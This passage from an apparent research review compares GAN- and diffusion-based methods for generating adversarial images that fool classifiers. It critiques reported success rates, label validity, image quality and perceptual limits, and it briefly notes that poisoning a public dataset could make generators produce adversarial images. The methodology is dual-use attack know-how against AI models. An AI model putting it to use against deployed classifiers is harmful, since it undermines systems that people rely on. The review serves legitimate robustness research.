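People checked the labels only on MNIST. Twenty participants each looked for digits of the wrong class among 50 images from each attack, which gave 1,000 judgements per attack. They flagged 425 for the GAN and 102 for AdvDiff, so label validity was about 58% for the GAN and 90% for AdvDiff. If these rates hold for the images that fooled the ordinary LeNet, the verified success rates over all attempts were about 51% for the GAN and 85% for AdvDiff.

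The gap is too large to be chance if the 50 images were typical, but the GAN search may have been poorly tuned. Song and colleagues reported 85.2% label validity for their own targeted attack on MNIST, only a little below AdvDiff's figure. On ImageNet, the GAN search was also at a disadvantage because BigGAN has no auxiliary classifier. Unless Dai and colleagues trained one, nothing in the search favored images that kept their source class.

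Dai and colleagues argue that GANs are unsuitable for these attacks because changing the latent code moves it away from the codes the generator was trained on. The FIDs do not support this, because the attack raised FID by about 32% for both BigGAN and the diffusion model. So AdvDiff's lower final FID comes from starting with a better generator.

Inception scores drop much more for BigGAN, but Dai and colleagues note that images lower the score when they also fool the network used for scoring. The BigGAN images fooled an Inception network 35.3% of the time, compared with 14.9% for AdvDiff's. An untargeted version of AdvDiff fooled it 42.7% of the time, and its Inception score fell by 45%, nearly as much as BigGAN's. Transfer doesn't fully explain the drops, since another diffusion attack's score fell by 46% with a transfer rate of only 20.0%.

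BigGAN's images also transferred better than AdvDiff's to ResNet-152 and to ViT-B, a transformer classifier, though some of that advantage may come from images of the wrong class.

Dai and colleagues also used AdvDiff's images to train an MNIST classifier. With 1,000 images per digit, its accuracy under a new AdvDiff attack rose from 7.9% to about 32%. Similar training by Dunn and colleagues had stopped the AC-GAN search, but they made new attack images at every training step. The two results therefore do not show that diffusion attacks are harder to defend against.

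*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a second direct comparison, on an adversarially trained classifier of celebrities' gender. It reports a success rate of 99.1% for its diffusion attack and 91.1% for the AC-GAN. The AC-GAN figure is identical to the label validity that Song and colleagues published for this task, which they measured only on images that had fooled the classifier. The diffusion figure seems to be a fooling rate, since Fazlija and colleagues list the paper among those that used only automatic measures of quality. If so, the two percentages measure different things and cannot show which attack succeeds more often.

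AdvDiffuser took 12.8 seconds per image and had an FID of 8.4, while the AC-GAN took 23.6 seconds and had an FID of 15.6. The AC-GAN also sometimes failed to generate a coherent face.

### Editing a photograph during denoising

AdvDiffuser runs PGD on the partly denoised image at every step. Each attack stays within an $\ell_2$ ball whose radius shrinks as the amount of noise in the step decreases.

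To edit an existing photograph, the attack also computes a mask $m$ that is close to 1 where the classifier sees the main object and close to 0 elsewhere. At each step, it mixes the attacked image $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ with a copy of the photograph that has the same amount of noise:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1} + (1 - m) \odot \hat{x}_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 0.9, the photograph contributes 90% of the resulting pixel value, so most of the changes are in the background. This protects the label better than an unrestricted search does. However, the mask comes from the attacked classifier, which may be wrong about where the object is.

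On ImageNet, one adversarially trained network has a best known accuracy of 38.1% under pixel changes of up to 4/255. AdvDiffuser reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the original images. A rival attack based on PGD reduced accuracy to 2.5%, but with an LPIPS distance of 0.24.

The paper's claim of success rates near 100% does not hold on CIFAR-10. Its table of "attack success rates" lists 0.27% for an undefended network, which makes sense only if the table reports the accuracy remaining after the attack. On that reading, the three defended networks still classified 10% to 12% of the images correctly.

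### Fine-tuning the model for one photograph

In *TRAIL*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change the diffusion model's weights instead. Their attack starts from a photograph and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for 100 iterations. One loss term rewards misclassification, and another penalises the average squared difference from the photograph. The attack then adds a small amount of noise to the photograph (eight steps out of 80) and removes it with the altered model.

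Computing gradients through every denoising step would take a lot of memory and give unstable results. TRAIL avoids this by stopping at a random step, predicting the clean image directly from there, and computing gradients through that one prediction. A GAN does not need this shortcut because it generates an image in one pass.

The goal is to fool classifiers the attacker cannot access. With ResNet-50 as the substitute network, TRAIL's images fooled seven other classifiers 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 67.3% for DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion attack. About 10 percentage points of each figure are errors the classifiers already made on the unaltered photographs. The error rate of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, rose only from 6.9% to 25.1%. Xue and colleagues do not report asking people to label the images.

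They chose diffusion models over GANs because diffusion models can serve as classifiers with certified robustness, a guarantee GANs lack. But a model's robustness as a classifier does not show that it generates images that fool other classifiers, and their experiments include no GAN for comparison.

### Using only the autoencoder

Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, which an autoencoder converts to and from pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder without the denoising. The attack encodes a photograph, changes the compressed image over 150 gradient steps to raise a substitute classifier's loss, and decodes the result. Each step averages the loss over four random resizings and crops so that the attack survives ordinary image processing.

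With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the autoencoder attack's images fooled eight other classifiers 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.9% for DiffAttack. The autoencoder attack was also faster than DiffAttack, taking 38 seconds per image instead of 68, but a simple pixel attack took half a second.

The loss penalises any pixel change above 16/255, but this limit has little force. If no pixel exceeded it, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, would be at least

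$$20 \log_{10}(255/16) = 24.0 \text{ dB}.$$

The attack averaged 22.3 dB with ResNet-50 as the substitute and 18.8 dB with the older VGG-16. These are root-mean-square changes of about 20/255 and 29/255, so even the typical change was larger than the supposed maximum. Raising the limit from 4/255 to 32/255 also made almost no difference to the success rate. The comparison with pixel attacks gives the new method an advantage, because the pixel attacks changed the images less, at 24.9 to 27.8 dB across the three substitute networks.

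People could see the changes. Eight participants in a study judged 19.0% of the attack's images to be original, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered photographs and 57.0% of DiffAttack's images. Shaar and colleagues did not ask the participants what the images showed. Participants in the much larger SCOOTER study also noticed the changes made by diffusion attacks.

The diffusion attacks differ in how strictly they limit the changes:

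| Attack | Starting image | What changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | None | Intermediate images and starting noise | None, only a chosen step size |
| AdvDiffuser | None or a photograph | Intermediate images | Strict $\ell_2$ limit at each step, none on the total |
| TRAIL | Photograph | Model weights and intermediate codes | Penalty on pixel distance |
| Latent Transfer Attack | Photograph | Autoencoder's code | Penalty above 16/255, often exceeded |

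### What each generator offers an attacker

Fine-tuned GANs are faster than diffusion models when the attacker needs many images. A fine-tuned GAN makes an image in one pass, while AdvDiff's ImageNet setting takes 1,000 denoising steps per image (five rounds of 200). A latent search is slower because it runs the GAN hundreds of times. This difference may explain why Dai and colleagues call diffusion slower than GANs in an appendix, although AdvDiff was slightly faster than the GAN search in their timings.

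Fine-tuning also takes less computation with a GAN. Dunn and colleagues needed only 40 steps to make most of BigGAN's images fool a classifier, and could then generate as many as they liked. TRAIL repeats its 100 iterations for every photograph. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) is closer to the GAN approach. It trains a new diffusion model on images that an attacker has already altered, and the model then produces adversarial images by ordinary denoising, without a gradient step for each one. Classification accuracy fell in proportion to the share of altered training images, so someone who tampers with a public dataset could make other people's generators produce adversarial images.

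A GAN's short latent code helps an attacker who has no gradients. Nesmachnow and Toutouh's evolutionary search had to adjust only 100 numbers for an MNIST digit, whereas a diffusion model that works on pixels starts from 784. But a small change to a short code can alter the whole picture, including its class.

Diffusion models cover more of the variety in real photographs than GANs do. Dai and colleagues measured recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator can make, at 0.21 for BigGAN and 0.73 for their diffusion model. An attacker who searches BigGAN's outputs will therefore miss many images that people would accept. The gap matters less for digits and faces, which GANs generate fairly well.

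Photographs are easier to edit with a diffusion model's autoencoder, which handles more varied scenes than GAN inversion, but neither method reproduces a photograph exactly. In Shaar and colleagues' test, encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack gave a PSNR of 26.0 dB. That corresponds to a typical error of about 13/255, most of their 16/255 limit.

### Whether researchers still propose GAN attacks

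Researchers still use GANs, mainly for small or specialised data. Nesmachnow and Toutouh published their search of a conditional GAN in 2025, and Zalameda and colleagues applied AT-GAN to walking skeletons in 2026. Some work combines the two kinds of generator. *基于Diff-AdvGAN的图像对抗样本生成方法*, a Chinese journal paper that came after AdvDiff, calls its method Diff-AdvGAN.

Recent papers have moved from GANs to diffusion models for generating varied photographs. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) extend AdvDiff so that the generated image can follow a reference photograph, and they dismiss GANs as unstable and prone to poor image quality. With ResNet-50 as the substitute model, their attack fooled other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, barely more than AdvDiff's 49.7%. They compare it with pixel, colour and diffusion attacks, but not with a GAN.

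TRAIL and Latent Transfer Attack also leave GANs out of their experiments. Khine and colleagues' 2026 paper is an exception, since it uses Latent-HSJA, a StyleGAN2 attack, as a baseline for faces. Most of the direct evidence that diffusion works better than GANs for making adversarial images from scratch therefore still comes from the two 2023 papers. Only one of them includes a human check of the labels, which covered 50 digits per attack.
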